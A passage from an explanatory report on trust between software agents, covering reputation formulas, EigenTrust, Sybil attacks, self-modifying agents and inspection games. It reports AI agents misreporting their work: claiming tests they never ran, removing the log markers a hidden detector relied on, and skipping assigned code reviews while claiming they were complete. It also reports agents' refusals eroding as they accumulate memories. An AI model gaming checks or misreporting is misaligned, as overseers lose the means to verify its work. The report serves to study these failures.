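A buyer's agent with no record of its own can ask other buyers. The simplest method is to add up their counts. If one buyer reports 10 successes and 1 failure with the supplier, and another reports 38 successes and 1 failure, the totals are 48 and 2, and the estimate is again 0.94. The reports have to be true, and they have to be independent, because a delivery that two agents both report would otherwise count twice.

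Jøsang and Ismail therefore discount each report according to the reporter's own standing. Suppose the buyer has found a reporter's advice good g times and bad b times. It then multiplies the successes and failures in that reporter's account by

2g ÷ ((b + 2)(s + f + 2) + 2g)

If the reporter has given good advice eight times and never bad advice, its report of 48 successes and 2 failures counts as only 6.4 successes and 0.27 failures, and the estimate falls from 0.94 to 0.85. If it has given good advice twice and bad advice six times, the estimate is 0.59. A stranger's report has no effect, so the estimate stays at 0.5.

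The formula also limits how much a reporter gains by exaggerating. A report never counts for more than 2g ÷ (b + 2) observations, however many deliveries the reporter claims to have seen. For the reporter with eight good pieces of advice, the limit is eight.

But the buyer may not know the reporters either. To judge them, it would need reports about them, then reports about whoever made those reports, and so on. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina (2003), in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, deal with this regress by calculating every agent's standing at once. They designed the method for file-sharing networks in which anonymous computers were distributing fake or infected files.

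Each agent first subtracts its bad dealings with every other agent from its good ones and treats a negative result as zero. It then divides each result by their total, so that the scores it gives add up to 1. The score that agent i gives agent j is c_ij. Because each agent's scores must add up to 1, an agent can't inflate its friends' standing by claiming thousands of good dealings with them.

The calculation then repeats one update until the numbers settle:

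t_j(next) = (1 − a) × Σ_i c_ij t_i + a × p_j

Here t_j is the standing of agent j. The sum adds up the praise j receives, weighting each share by the standing of the agent that gives it. The second term reserves a fraction a of all standing for a few agents that the network's designers trust from the start, and p_j is agent j's share of that reserve.

The example below sets a to zero. Agent A has had ten good dealings with B and two bad ones with C, so it gives B all its praise. B has had five good dealings with each of A and C, so it gives each half. C has had eight with A and two with B, so it gives 0.8 to A and 0.2 to B. All three start with equal standing.

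| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 0.433 | 0.400 | 0.167 |
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.467 | 0.200 |
| 3 | 0.393 | 0.373 | 0.233 |
| 4 | 0.373 | 0.440 | 0.187 |
| Settled | 0.375 | 0.417 | 0.208 |

In the second round, for instance, A gets half of B's 0.400 and 0.8 of C's 0.167, which makes 0.333. After one round A is ahead, because it receives the most praise when everyone's opinion counts equally. B finishes ahead because its praise comes mainly from A, while much of A's comes from C, whose opinion carries little weight. An agent's standing is the share of time that a wanderer would spend with it if the wanderer moved from agent to agent, each time following a recommendation at random.

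Kamvar and colleagues tested the method in a simulated network of 63 good computers, three of them trusted from the start, and a growing number of malicious ones that always sent bad files. With EigenTrust, bad files made up around 10 per cent of downloads. Some of these came from the good computers, which sent a bad file by accident 5 per cent of the time, so the malicious ones had little success.

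The pump manufacturer could not use these scores alone, because they always add up to 1 and so rank agents without showing whether even the best is good enough. B's 0.417 is its share of the total trust, not its chance of keeping a promise, so the manufacturer could not compare it with the 0.7 that the order requires. A buyer could use EigenTrust to decide how much to believe each reporter, and the beta method to estimate the chance of delivery from their reports.

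EigenTrust also assumes that agents which supply good files give honest reports, but an agent can supply good files and still report dishonestly. Kamvar and colleagues describe a threat in which one group of computers supplies only good files and uses the reputation it earns to promote a second group that supplies only bad ones.

### False praise

Jøsang and Ismail recount how three men tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had built up good ratings by praising each other and making honest sales. The sale fell through only because the buyer became suspicious just before paying.

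Even ratings from real customers can mislead. *Distributed Reputation Management for Electronic Commerce* cites research by Resnick and colleagues, who found that eBay ratings were almost always positive and that buyers' and sellers' ratings of each other were closely correlated. This suggests that people returned favours and took revenge. If an agent simply adds up reports, false blame can do as much harm as false praise. After 19 invented complaints, the score of a supplier with 48 successes and 2 failures drops below 0.7, and the supplier loses the pump order.

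One defence against a record built on small sales is to give large transactions more weight, as Jøsang and Ismail suggest. Suppose an order for 7,000 counts as one observation, so an order for 100 counts as one seventieth. Fifty honest sales at 100 each then count as only 0.71 of a success, giving an estimate of 0.63 instead of the 0.98 they would give if every sale counted equally. This makes a fraud more expensive to prepare, but an honest workshop that has filled only small orders gets the same 0.63.

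A network needs another defence against groups that praise only their own members. Suppose the honest agents, misled by a few good deliveries, each give 5 per cent of their praise to such a group. If a is zero, the group gains standing in every round and loses none, so it eventually holds all of it. If a is 0.2 and the designers trust only honest agents from the start, the group ends up with a sixth of the standing. Raising a to 0.5 cuts its share to about 5 per cent.

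At that setting, however, at least half of all standing belongs to the agents the designers chose. A newcomer that has never dealt with them, or with anyone they recommend, has little chance of building a reputation, even if it works well. The choice of agents is also critical, because a single member of the dishonest group among them would permanently supply the group with standing. Kamvar and colleagues suggest keeping the list very short, perhaps limiting it to the network's designers, and leave better ways of choosing to later research.

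### Fake identities

Creating a software agent costs almost nothing, so one operator can register a thousand of them and have them all vouch for a bad supplier. Security researchers call this a Sybil attack. If a buyer adds up reports without weighting them, far fewer identities are enough. A supplier with 2 successes and 8 failures has an estimate of 0.25, and 19 fake customers who each report one good delivery raise it above 0.7.

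Weighting by standing removes most of the benefit, because new identities have no standing to pass on. In the example with a at 0.2, the dishonest group gets a sixth of all standing whether it has two members or two thousand, provided honest agents still give it only 5 per cent of their praise. But a larger group may find it easier to win that praise, since each member can trick somebody with a few good deliveries.

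Giving little weight to new customers' reports also disadvantages honest new suppliers. Their first customers are often new themselves, so truthful praise from them counts for as little as a fake customer's. A market can also charge for each identity or require proof of which firm is behind it. Either measure makes it harder for a fraudster to maintain a thousand identities, but a charge burdens small firms more than large ones.

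### Fresh names

An agent with a bad record may return under a new name. Under the beta method, the supplier with 2 successes and 8 failures would raise its estimated trustworthiness from 0.25 to 0.5 by doing so.

One remedy is to give strangers a lower starting score. If the buyer begins with one imaginary success and nine imaginary failures, a newcomer starts at 0.1 and the bad supplier gains nothing by changing its name. But an honest newcomer now needs 21 successful deliveries in a row to rise above 0.7, instead of two. Kamvar and colleagues go further and start every newcomer at zero. Their method also turns negative scores into zeros, so an agent gives no share of its praise to either a stranger or a known cheat.

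A charge for new names works differently, because the cheat has to pay it after every fraud. Cheating earns the supplier in the pump example an extra 3,000, so a charge above 3,000 makes it unprofitable to cheat and rename. But that charge also takes more than three quarters of the 4,000 that an honest newcomer earns on its first order.

Newcomers can't build a record if every buyer avoids them. Kamvar and colleagues therefore have their simulated computers pick a supplier with zero standing 10 per cent of the time, which spreads the risk of trying unknown suppliers across buyers. The pump manufacturer might likewise give a newcomer a small trial order.

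Fake identities can also undermine this arrangement. Suppose nine honest newcomers are competing for that 10 per cent, so each has about a 1.1 per cent chance of being picked for a given purchase. If a fraudster adds 91 fake newcomers, each honest newcomer's chance falls to 0.1 per cent, and buyers pick a fake one in about nine purchases out of a hundred.

Buyers also shut newcomers out if they always choose the agent with the highest standing. When Kamvar and colleagues tried this with 20 honest computers, one came to supply almost every file it could. It was a different one in each run, so its lead owed more to early luck than to merit. When buyers instead chose at random, with odds proportional to standing, the computer that had taken over supplied only 8 per cent of downloads, and the network kept out bad files just as well.

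### What a single number hides

All these methods give each agent a single score. Castelfranchi and Falcone (1998), in *Principles of Trust for MAS* (multi-agent systems), hold that trust consists of particular beliefs and goals. In *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability* (2000), they criticise the purely quantitative view of trust in economics and game theory as opaque. On their account, an agent needs a theory of another's mind to trust it. To trust a sales program, for example, the agent would need some idea of the program's abilities and goals.

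The objection matters in practice because a probability does not show why an agent fails. If three suppliers have each delivered 40 out of 50 orders, the beta estimate for each is 0.79 and the expected profit on the pump order is 885. The buyer's agent should still treat them differently if they failed for different reasons.

| Why the ten orders failed | What the buyer's agent should do |
|---|---|
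| Inability: all ten were for thin-walled castings, which the workshop cannot make | Buy castings elsewhere and keep ordering other parts |
| Unwillingness: each time, a larger customer offered more for the machines | Pay on delivery, or agree a penalty that exceeds what the supplier gains by switching |
| Circumstance: a strike closed the port that the supplier ships through | Keep the supplier, and hold spare parts or order earlier |

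Penalising the first supplier would not help, because it cannot make castings. Replacing the third with a neighbour that ships through the same port would not help either. The figure of 0.79 is also wrong for the first supplier's next order, whether or not it is for castings. The supplier has succeeded in none of its ten attempts at castings, which gives an estimate of 1 ÷ 12, or 0.08, and in all 40 of its other orders, which gives an estimate of 0.98.

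Keeping a separate record for each kind of task, as Taddeo's method already requires, recovers some of this but leaves less evidence for each estimate. If a buyer's agent divides its record of 50 perfect deliveries equally among ten kinds of part, the estimate for each kind is only 0.86, compared with 0.98 when all 50 are counted together.

Separate records are less useful against unwillingness, because a supplier that intends to cheat can behave perfectly until an order is worth cheating on, as the sellers of the fake painting did. The buyer has to consider what the supplier could gain by cheating this time. A language-model agent may also be unwilling because of its standing instructions, such as one to put large customers first.

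In their 1998 paper, Castelfranchi and Falcone calculate a degree of trust from its components and use it to decide whether to delegate a task. Hübner, Ben-Naim and colleagues build on this model with a formal analysis of trust and reputation that is qualitative rather than numerical. Marsh had already separated competence from trust, but his threshold formula adds the two together, so high competence can make up for very low trust.

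The problem becomes more serious where software acts on scores automatically. *OpenKedge* (He and Yu, 2026) proposes a protocol for AI agents that change shared computer systems. When two changes conflict, the protocol chooses between them using each agent's trust score, its role and how recent the information is. In one example, a scheduling agent uses old data to mark a service as offline while an operator marks it as online. The scheduling agent may have an excellent record and still be wrong because its data is old, so a rule based only on trust scores could let the mistake stand.

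A supplier that delivers late has good reason to blame the strike at the port, so the buyer's agent needs other evidence of the cause. It can check how the 20 other suppliers that ship through that port did in the same weeks. If 18 of them also delivered late, the strike is a good explanation, but if only one did, it probably isn't.

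## Trusting an agent that changes after deployment

A record of 48 deliveries out of 50 shows how an agent behaved on those orders. If the supplier has since changed the agent's language model, or the agent has rewritten its own instructions, it may handle the next order differently under the same name. The beta estimate can't allow for this because it treats the agent's chance of success as fixed.

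Buyers rely on what they remember of a salesman, even though people change. Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf argue in their 2011 paper that change is a much worse problem with software, and that developers should largely give up self-modification.

### The case against self-modification

People's habits mostly change gradually, which gives those around them time to adjust. A program, however, consists of discrete instructions, so altering a few of them can transform its behaviour at once. Programs also run faster than people can follow, and an agent could modify itself several times during one slow conversation with a customer. The customer would then be relying on experience with an agent that no longer exists, and the modified agent could exploit that reliance.

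A developer can test a fixed program before releasing it, though even that is difficult for software of modest complexity. If the program can rewrite itself, those tests cover only the version that existed at the time, and nobody can test every version it might turn into as it responds to unforeseen events. Safeguards that the agent cannot alter might make the problem manageable, but Grodzinsky and her co-authors warn that a later modification may change even these. They conclude that developers should severely limit self-modification after deployment, and might do best to avoid it.

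The point about speed matters less between machines, because a purchasing program can request a sales program's version number before every message, which no human customer would bother to do. The point about testing is stronger, and it applies whoever makes the change. Old test results become as doubtful when a vendor upgrades the model overnight as when an agent edits its own code.

But the recommendation is hard to apply. Grodzinsky and her co-authors define an artificial agent as something that adapts, and they count anything from changing the value of one variable to rewriting the program as adaptation. An agent that remembers a customer's last order modifies itself in the mildest sense, so developers need a way to decide which changes are too large. They also wanted limits on neural networks, but developers have since used them more widely, and every large language model is built on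 them.

### When a changed agent stops being the same agent

Grodzinsky and her co-authors ask when a changed agent becomes a different one, and when a reasonable partner should stop relying on its history with the agent. They leave both questions open and add the complication that partners may have dealt with different versions. If one buyer dealt with last month's version of a supplier's agent and another with a version from two years ago, their combined reports don't describe any single version.

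For some purposes, it hardly matters whether a changed agent is still the same agent. The supplier still owes the parts its agent promised before the change. But to predict how the next deal will go, the buyer needs to know whether past deals are still good evidence, and that depends on the task as well as on the change. On-time delivery depends mostly on the workshop, so the delivery record may be almost as useful after the agent gets a new model, but the same new model could make a clean record of keeping customers' drawings confidential nearly worthless.

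A supplier can also take advantage of the uncertainty. It will want an updated agent to count as new if the old record is bad, and as the same agent if the record is good. The buyer can counter this by counting failures from before the update at full weight and earlier successes at reduced weight. That is unfair to a supplier whose update fixed the fault, so the buyer should relax the rule when the supplier can show what went wrong and what it changed.

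### How long a good record hides a change

Suppose the pump manufacturer's agent pays in advance only when its estimate of the supplier is at least 0.9. After an update, a supplier's agent that used to succeed 96 per cent of the time drops to 50 per cent. If it had 48 successes in 50 orders, the buyer's expected estimate after n more orders is

(49 + 0.5n) ÷ (52 + n)

This expected estimate falls below 0.9 after 6 orders. With a record of 480 out of 500, it would be (481 + 0.5n) ÷ (502 + n), which falls below 0.9 only after 74 orders. At a 50 per cent success rate, the manufacturer loses 2,000 on an average order, so the delay costs it about 12,000 in the first case and 148,000 in the second, or about twelve times as much when the good record is ten times as long.

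A long good record also weakens an agent's reason to behave well. In peer-to-peer streaming, computers pass pieces of video to one another, and *A Trust-based Pollution Attack Prevention Scheme in Peer-to-Peer Streaming Networks* (2014) points out that a few bad pieces hardly lower a computer's score once it is high. The scheme therefore gives evidence less weight as it ages, and bad dealings count for longer than good ones.

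A simple way to give older evidence less weight is to multiply the old counts by 0.95 before adding each new result. The latest order counts as 1, the one before as 0.95, the one before that as 0.9025, and so on. These weights add up to at most 20, so even a record of 500 orders counts as only 20. The table shows how different rates affect the assessment of a supplier with a long record at 96 per cent.

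| Discount per order | Orders the record is worth | Estimate before the change | Orders until a drop to 50 per cent takes the expected estimate below 0.9 | Estimate if an unchanged supplier fails once by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (480 of 500) | 500 | 0.958 | 74 | 0.956 |
| 1% | 100 | 0.951 | 12 | 0.942 |
| 2% | 50 | 0.942 | 5 | 0.924 |
| 5% | 20 | 0.918 | 1 | 0.875 |

At 5 per cent the change shows at once, but so does bad luck. A supplier that is as good as ever falls below 0.9 after one chance failure and loses the buyer's trust. It would need eight successes in a row to get back above 0.9, but it can't earn them because the buyer has stopped ordering. A supplier keeps the buyer's trust after a new failure if it has made at least 31 good deliveries since the last one, but an agent that succeeds 96 per cent of the time has only a 28 per cent chance of managing 31 in a row.

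The 2 per cent rate looks like a good compromise in this example, but a different threshold or a smaller drop would call for a different rate. ElSalamouny, Krukow and Sassone (2009) treat the choice more rigorously in *An analysis of the exponential decay principle in probabilistic trust models*. They criticise earlier researchers for ignoring changes in behaviour or dealing with them ad hoc. They use a hidden Markov model, in which an agent switches between states that the observer cannot see, and derive a formula for the error in the discounted estimate. *A Probabilistic Approach for Maintaining Trust Based on Evidence* (2014) adjusts the discount automatically to how changeable the other agent has been. That should help with a supplier whose quality fluctuates. It probably helps less when an agent has been steady for 500 orders and gets a new model overnight, because its past behaviour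 gives no reason to discount quickly.

In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026), language-model agents use a beta estimate with discounting. Five parties negotiate a series of projects while one secretly tries to prevent any agreement. After each game, the model counts good and bad conduct by the others, and a fixed rule discounts the earlier counts and calculates the trust scores. The agents identified the saboteur within a few games. However, the saboteur followed the same policy from the start, so the experiment doesn't show how quickly the agents would notice that a reliable partner had changed.

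### Experiments with agents that change themselves

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a coding agent that edits its own source code. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes itself only after proving that the change is beneficial, but it uses tests instead of proof. The system keeps an archive of working versions, starting with one simple agent. In each round it picks a version to modify, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. That version analyses the logs of its own test results, proposes a feature and adds it to its own code. The system then tests the new version on 10 programming tasks, on 50 more if it can still edit code, and on a larger set if it is among the best so far.

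The researchers kept the underlying language model fixed, so the agent could change only the software around it. After 80 rounds, the best version solved 50 per cent of the tasks in SWE-bench, a collection of repairs to real software, compared with 20 per cent for the original. It had added a more precise editing tool and a procedure for making several attempts and choosing the best one.

However, two modifications in the line that led to the best version made the agent worse than its parent. The value of the changes also depended on the model. When the researchers replaced the model with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the final version solved 59.5 per cent of 200 tasks and the original solved 19 per cent. With o3-mini, the figures were 33 and 23 per cent. A partner that had tested the software with one model would have had a poor idea of how it performed with the other.

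In another run, the model sometimes wrote that it had run software tests when it hadn't. To catch this, Zhang and colleagues had the agent's code add special markers to the log whenever the agent used a tool, and a detector checked whether the model had imitated those markers in its text. One version of the agent reached a perfect score after only two modifications because it had removed the code that wrote the markers, despite an instruction not to change them, which left the detector nothing to find. The researchers had hidden the detector from the agent, but the detector depended on code that the agent could edit.

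Agents can also become less safe without cheating on any test. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "misevolution" for cases where an agent's changes to itself lead to unintended harm. In one experiment, a coding agent initially refused 99.4 per cent of requests to write harmful code. It then solved ordinary programming problems for three rounds and stored the strategies it had learned. With those strategies in its memory and the model's weights unchanged, it refused 54.4 per cent.

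Changing how an agent organises its work had a similar effect. An optimiser that selected only for programming performance produced a harmless-looking procedure in which the agent writes three solutions and combines them. With this procedure, the share of harmful requests the agent refused fell from 36.3 to 5.6 per cent. The combining step tended to favour the most detailed solution, which for a harmful request was often the most dangerous.

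Another experiment by Shao and colleagues most closely resembles the case of the supplier's agent. They simulated 100 rounds of customer service and gave the agent ten test queries after every ten rounds. Its behaviour stayed stable until round 60 and then suddenly got much worse. The logs showed that shortly before, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and concluded that refunds lead to good ratings. With self-training, by contrast, safety declined gradually. A sales agent could similarly learn that promising an early date pleases customers, and a buyer that had watched it for 50 orders would have had no warning.

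Tools that an agent makes can cause harm in later tasks. In 25 test cases, an agent first received a harmless task for which it might write a tool, then a similar task in which a flaw in that tool could do damage. Across eight models, agents behaved unsafely in an average of 65.5 per cent of the second tasks. Agents were also bad at judging other people's code. Shao and colleagues inserted malicious code into popular software projects and offered them to six models. Even the most cautious model rejected only 7.3 per cent of the projects.

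Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, asked whether the decline is caused by the contents of the memory or just by the longer input. They let agents build up memories from harmless tasks only, then gave the agents harmful requests to carry out in a web browser. In a control condition, they replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length.

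| Model | Harmful requests carried out, no memory | With memories of harmless tasks | With extra text of equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

The extra text made little difference, so the memories themselves were responsible. Zhao and colleagues explain that such memories contain many examples of completing tasks and hardly any of declining to act. The more memories an agent retrieved, the less safe it became, and no model returned to its original level of safety by itself. Memories of refusing harmful tasks reduced the problem but also made agents refuse harmless ones.

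Part of the decline reflects greater competence. In some of the cases the researchers inspected, the memory had only helped the agent format its output correctly, which let it complete a harmful task it would previously have failed. For Claude 4.5 Sonnet, such cases made up 39 per cent of those inspected in a household simulation, but only 9 per cent in the browser. The experiments also used research prototypes, and newer models may resist better.

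The pump manufacturer's own record would probably not show such a decline. An agent that has learned to get things done may deliver more reliably than before, which raises the manufacturer's estimate of it. The same agent may also have become more willing to hand over the manufacturer's drawings when a stranger asks for them.

Self-modification can damage ordinary skills too. *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (2026) studied agents with room for 30 stored skills. As the agents took on new kinds of task, new skills overwrote old ones, and performance suffered most on the kinds they had learned first. A supplier's agent that spends a month on castings might then be worse at machined parts than it was before.

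### Controls on an agent's changes

The least demanding control is version disclosure, in which an agent tells its partners which version they are dealing with. A buyer can then discount the old record once, when the version changes, instead of a little after every order. Suppose the buyer learns of a new model and cuts the old record to a tenth of its weight, so that 480 out of 500 counts as 48 out of 50. The estimate falls only from 0.958 to 0.942, but a drop in reliability to 50 per cent now shows after 6 orders instead of 74. A single chance failure still leaves the estimate at about 0.92, so it doesn't lead the buyer to expel a good supplier.

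A version number for the agent alone is not enough, because an unchanged agent may use a tool that has changed. Ken Thompson argued in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* that anyone who runs a program also relies on the compilers that produced it, and Pranav V and colleagues see the same pattern in AI agents that build on one another's work. A useful disclosure from the supplier would therefore cover the agent's model, standing instructions and tools, as well as any other agents it passes work to. The buyer also needs some reason to believe the disclosure, since a dishonest agent can report an old version number.

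Notice to partners goes further, because it arrives before the change takes effect. If a manufacturer has paid 7,000 for parts due in three weeks and the supplier plans to replace its model in the second week, notice gives the manufacturer time to have the delivery date confirmed. Suppliers have a reason not to give notice, since each one reduces their partners' trust somewhat. A buyer may have to write a duty to notify into the contract, with a penalty for updates it discovers by itself.

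Some developers protect certain components from modification. Zhang and colleagues ran their agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment from which it could not affect the host computer, and set strict time limits. They also suggest including a part that the agent can't modify, which could evaluate the rest of the system and stop it. As the deleted markers show, even a protected evaluator is useless if the agent controls the information the evaluator receives. The supplier should therefore keep its log of orders and payments in a system the agent can't write to. A spending limit is likewise safer if the bank enforces it than if it is only in the agent's instructions.

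Re-testing after each change would have caught much of the decline that Shao and colleagues measured, but only if the tests covered safety as well as performance. The coding agents got better at programming as they became less likely to refuse, so a developer who tested only their programming would have approved the update. In *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey of 683 papers, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) recommend checking anything new both when an agent stores it and when the agent later uses it, because a harmless note can become dangerous once the agent treats it as an instruction. For example, an agent could safely store a customer's remark that "early dates are always welcome" as a preference, but it could mislead every other customer if it later used the remark as a rule for quoting delivery dates.

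If an agent changes its tools mid-task, the developer has no obvious time to test it, so tests have to run automatically before each new tool's first use. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes one such agent, Live-SWE-Agent, which revises its own tools while repairing software. Shao and colleagues propose scanning every new tool for flaws and having a second model check it again whenever an agent reuses it, but they did not test this proposal.

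Restoring permissions in stages limits the damage from problems the tests miss. After an update, the buyer goes back to small orders, such as ten parts for 700, and restores the larger ones as good results come in. If the supplier's old record was 48 out of 50 and the buyer gives it a tenth of its former weight, the estimate falls to 0.83, and five good deliveries in a row bring it back to 0.9. An unknown supplier would need eight to reach the same level. This protects the buyer against an update that made the agent incompetent, but much less against an agent that has become dishonest and can wait for a large order before cheating.

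Rollback, or returning an agent to an earlier version, is easy with the Darwin Gödel Machine because its archive records which version produced which. Rollback also seems to work better than repair. Shao and colleagues told their coding agent to treat its memories as references, not rules, which raised its refusal rate from 54.4 to 66.9 per cent, still far below the original 99.4. Extra safety training after self-training also helped only a little. By contrast, the same models did nothing unsafe in the customer-service and similar tests when they had no memory. However, rollback also removes the useful things the agent has learned.

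Restoring the agent does not recover leaked drawings or money already paid, and the fault may return. If the supplier deletes its agent's rule about refunds but leaves the high ratings it learned the rule from, the agent may learn it again. Other agents may also have copied the rule. Chen and colleagues found little research on whether developers can repair everything derived from a bad memory, or on what happens once a restored agent starts adapting again.

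### Fixed agents and frequent updates

Keeping an agent fixed would make most of these controls unnecessary, but a fixed agent becomes outdated. If the supplier's agent learned its delivery times before a port introduced new inspections, it will keep promising parts in three weeks when they take five. Criminals can also study a fixed agent until they find a message that gets it to reveal confidential prices, and the same message will work every time. An agent's record describes how it behaved in particular surroundings, so the record can become misleading if either the agent or its surroundings change. An agent that can correct its delivery times may be more trustworthy than one that cannot, even though it is harder to test.

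This weakens the case for avoiding self-modification, but not the argument about testing. It also suggests treating different kinds of change differently. An agent that updates a table of shipping times changes only its information, and a developer can limit the figures it may enter. But if the agent rewrites its rules for handling confidential documents, it may be changing the only protection a buyer has.

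How often an agent changes determines which controls are practical. Suppose a supplier's agent updates itself after every five orders, and each update is large enough to invalidate its previous record. Even if a version makes five perfect deliveries, its estimated reliability reaches only 6 ÷ 7, or 0.86, so a buyer that requires 0.9 will never trust it. Staged permissions would keep the agent on small orders permanently. Partners would receive update notices so often that no human manager would read them, though a purchasing program could still process them. Long test programmes would also fail, because the agent would change again before they finished.

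Limits that apply to every version still work. A bank that caps each advance payment at 700 doesn't need to know which version is requesting the money. Short automatic tests remain useful if they finish before the new version starts work. Rollback also remains useful if the supplier saves a tested version often enough.

A buyer could also keep a record of updates. If 38 of a supplier's last 40 updates left its agent at least as reliable as before, the beta method gives a probability of 39 ÷ 42, or 0.93, that the next one will too. This record describes how the supplier changes its agent, and that process may stay the same from one version to the next. Part of the process is fixed in the Darwin Gödel Machine, because the agent cannot alter the procedure that selects and stores versions. But *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes two systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, that can also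 edit the procedure by which they modify themselves. If an agent can do this, the record of its past updates can go out of date in the same way as the record of its deliveries.

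## How much one agent should check another

Even with a well-kept record, the pump manufacturer's agent can only estimate how often a supplier will fail, and it still has to decide how many batches to inspect. Pranav V and colleagues cite research on automation by Lee and See, who treat both too little trust and too much as faults. A purchasing program trusts too little if it pays for inspections that cost more than the losses they prevent, and too much if it skips inspections that would have saved it money.

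Suppose an inspection costs the manufacturer 100, and a faulty batch that ends up in finished pumps costs it 2,000. If a batch is faulty with probability e, leaving it unopened costs 2,000 × e on average, so inspecting pays only if e is above 5 per cent. In general, the threshold is

e = c ÷ L

where c is the cost of checking and L is the loss from a fault that nobody catches. For a single batch, an agent with calibrated trust checks above this threshold and doesn't check below it. By the beta method, a new supplier with no failures gets below 5 per cent after 19 good batches. If one batch has been faulty, it needs 38 good ones.

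Inspections also miss faults. If a check finds a fault only with probability d, it prevents less loss and the threshold rises to c ÷ (d × L). *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment with faulty tools in which agents flagged an explicit error in 91 per cent of trials, but a plausible but wrong value in only 59 per cent. With detection at 59 per cent, the manufacturer should inspect only if more than 8.5 per cent of batches are faulty. Agents may also skip a check without saying so. The paper cites another study in which coding agents skipped files they had been told to review in 68 per cent of runs. In four fifths of those runs, they claimed a complete review or did not disclose the gap.

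### When the supplier responds to inspection

The threshold is based on a fixed fault rate, but a supplier that can save money by doing bad work will adjust to the inspections it expects. If the buyer inspects everything, the supplier has no reason to cheat, so the buyer wastes 100 on every batch. If the buyer then stops inspecting, cheating pays again. Game theorists call this an inspection game.

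Suppose the workshop can skip the heat treatment that hardens the parts, which saves it g = 200 if nobody notices. An inspection always reveals soft parts, and the workshop then ends up F = 800 worse off than if it had done the work. The buyer pays c = 100 to inspect and loses L = 2,000 if it accepts soft parts without inspecting them. The table shows what each side gains or loses compared with an honest delivery that nobody inspects.

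| | The supplier hardens the parts | The supplier cheats |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer inspects | Buyer −100, supplier 0 | Buyer −100, supplier −800 |
| The buyer does not inspect | Buyer 0, supplier 0 | Buyer −2,000, supplier +200 |

In every cell, one side would do better by switching. The only equilibrium is therefore one in which both choose at random, with probabilities that leave the other side nothing to gain by changing. If the buyer inspects with probability q, cheating earns the supplier on average

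(1 − q) × g − q × F

The supplier's average gain from cheating is zero, the same as from honest work, when the buyer inspects with probability q = g ÷ (g + F). If the supplier cheats with probability p, the buyer loses p × L on average by not inspecting and c by inspecting. These losses are equal when p = c ÷ L. With the figures above, the buyer inspects 20 per cent of batches and the supplier cheats on 5 per cent.

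*Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) explains that in inspection games generally, some cheating always remains in equilibrium. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) extends the game to several periods. The inspector has a limited number of inspections to spread across those periods, and the game ends once the inspector catches a violation. Both sides still choose at random.

Each side's behaviour depends on the other side's payoffs, which has some surprising effects.

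| Change | Batches inspected | Batches on which the supplier cheats |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 5% |
| Being caught costs the supplier 1,800 instead of 800 | 10% | 5% |
| Cheating saves the supplier 800 instead of 200 | 50% | 5% |
| An inspection costs 50 instead of 100 | 20% | 2.5% |
| A missed fault costs the buyer 4,000 instead of 2,000 | 20% | 2.5% |

A larger penalty lets the buyer inspect less but does not reduce cheating. Cheaper inspection does reduce it. If the supplier still cheated on 5 per cent of batches, the buyer would now inspect every batch, so the supplier has to cheat less often. The effect of the larger penalty also complicates Taddeo's idea of trust as saved supervision, because the buyer supervises half as much although the supplier is no more honest.

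Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025), in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, trace the inspection game to Tsebelis, who used it to illustrate the mistake of treating a responsive opponent as a fixed risk. They argue that penalties matter more than the equilibrium suggests. In their simulations, citizens and inspectors copied more successful members of their own group, and the rates of crime and inspection swung around the equilibrium until, by chance, one strategy died out. That strategy was much more likely to be crime when penalties were either high or barely above the gain from crime. Penalties in between were the least effective. When inspectors were extremely rare, the size of the penalty stopped mattering.

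Supplier programs that copy whatever instructions worked for their rivals may behave more like these imitators than like players who calculate exact probabilities, so a market operator shouldn't conclude from the equilibrium that fines are useless.

A buyer can also do better by committing in advance to an inspection rate. In equilibrium it loses 100 per batch on average, no less than if it inspected every batch. If it commits to inspecting a random 21 per cent of batches, cheating costs the supplier 10 on average, so the supplier works honestly and the buyer's cost falls to 21 per batch. But once the supplier is honest, the buyer can save that 21 by skipping the inspections, so the supplier needs some reason to believe they will happen.

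### Agents that fail without meaning to

In the inspection game, the trustee weighs g against F. But a language-model agent that misreads a drawing gains nothing by it, and the threat of a fine won't make it read better. Suppose it gets 8 per cent of batches wrong whatever the buyer does. Inspecting a random 20 per cent of batches would let four fifths of the faults through. Since 8 per cent is above the 5 per cent threshold, the buyer should inspect everything. If the error rate were a steady 3 per cent, the buyer should inspect nothing. The same rule applies to an agent that cheats at a fixed rate and ignores penalties.

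Errors can spread even when every agent is honest. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) had three agents debate questions after some of them had read a passage containing a relevant falsehood. Reading such a passage lowered a lone agent's accuracy by 12 to 43 percentage points. When one of the three had read it, debate was no more accurate than a majority vote without discussion, and on moral questions it was 7 to 12 points less accurate. Debate did better than voting only when most of the agents were misinformed. A one-sentence warning that the information might be unreliable recovered up to 18 points when the agents voted, and it did not significantly reduce accuracy when the information was true. A fine would have had no effect, because none of these agents stood to gain from the error.

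### An experiment on checking between language models

Yujiao Chen's *Trust Between AI Agents* measures how much language models check one another when checking has a downside for them. Four agents must escape from a room by giving a four-part password. Each agent knows one arithmetic puzzle, whose answer is one part of the password. For the other parts, it can see which agents vouch for an answer but not the answer itself.

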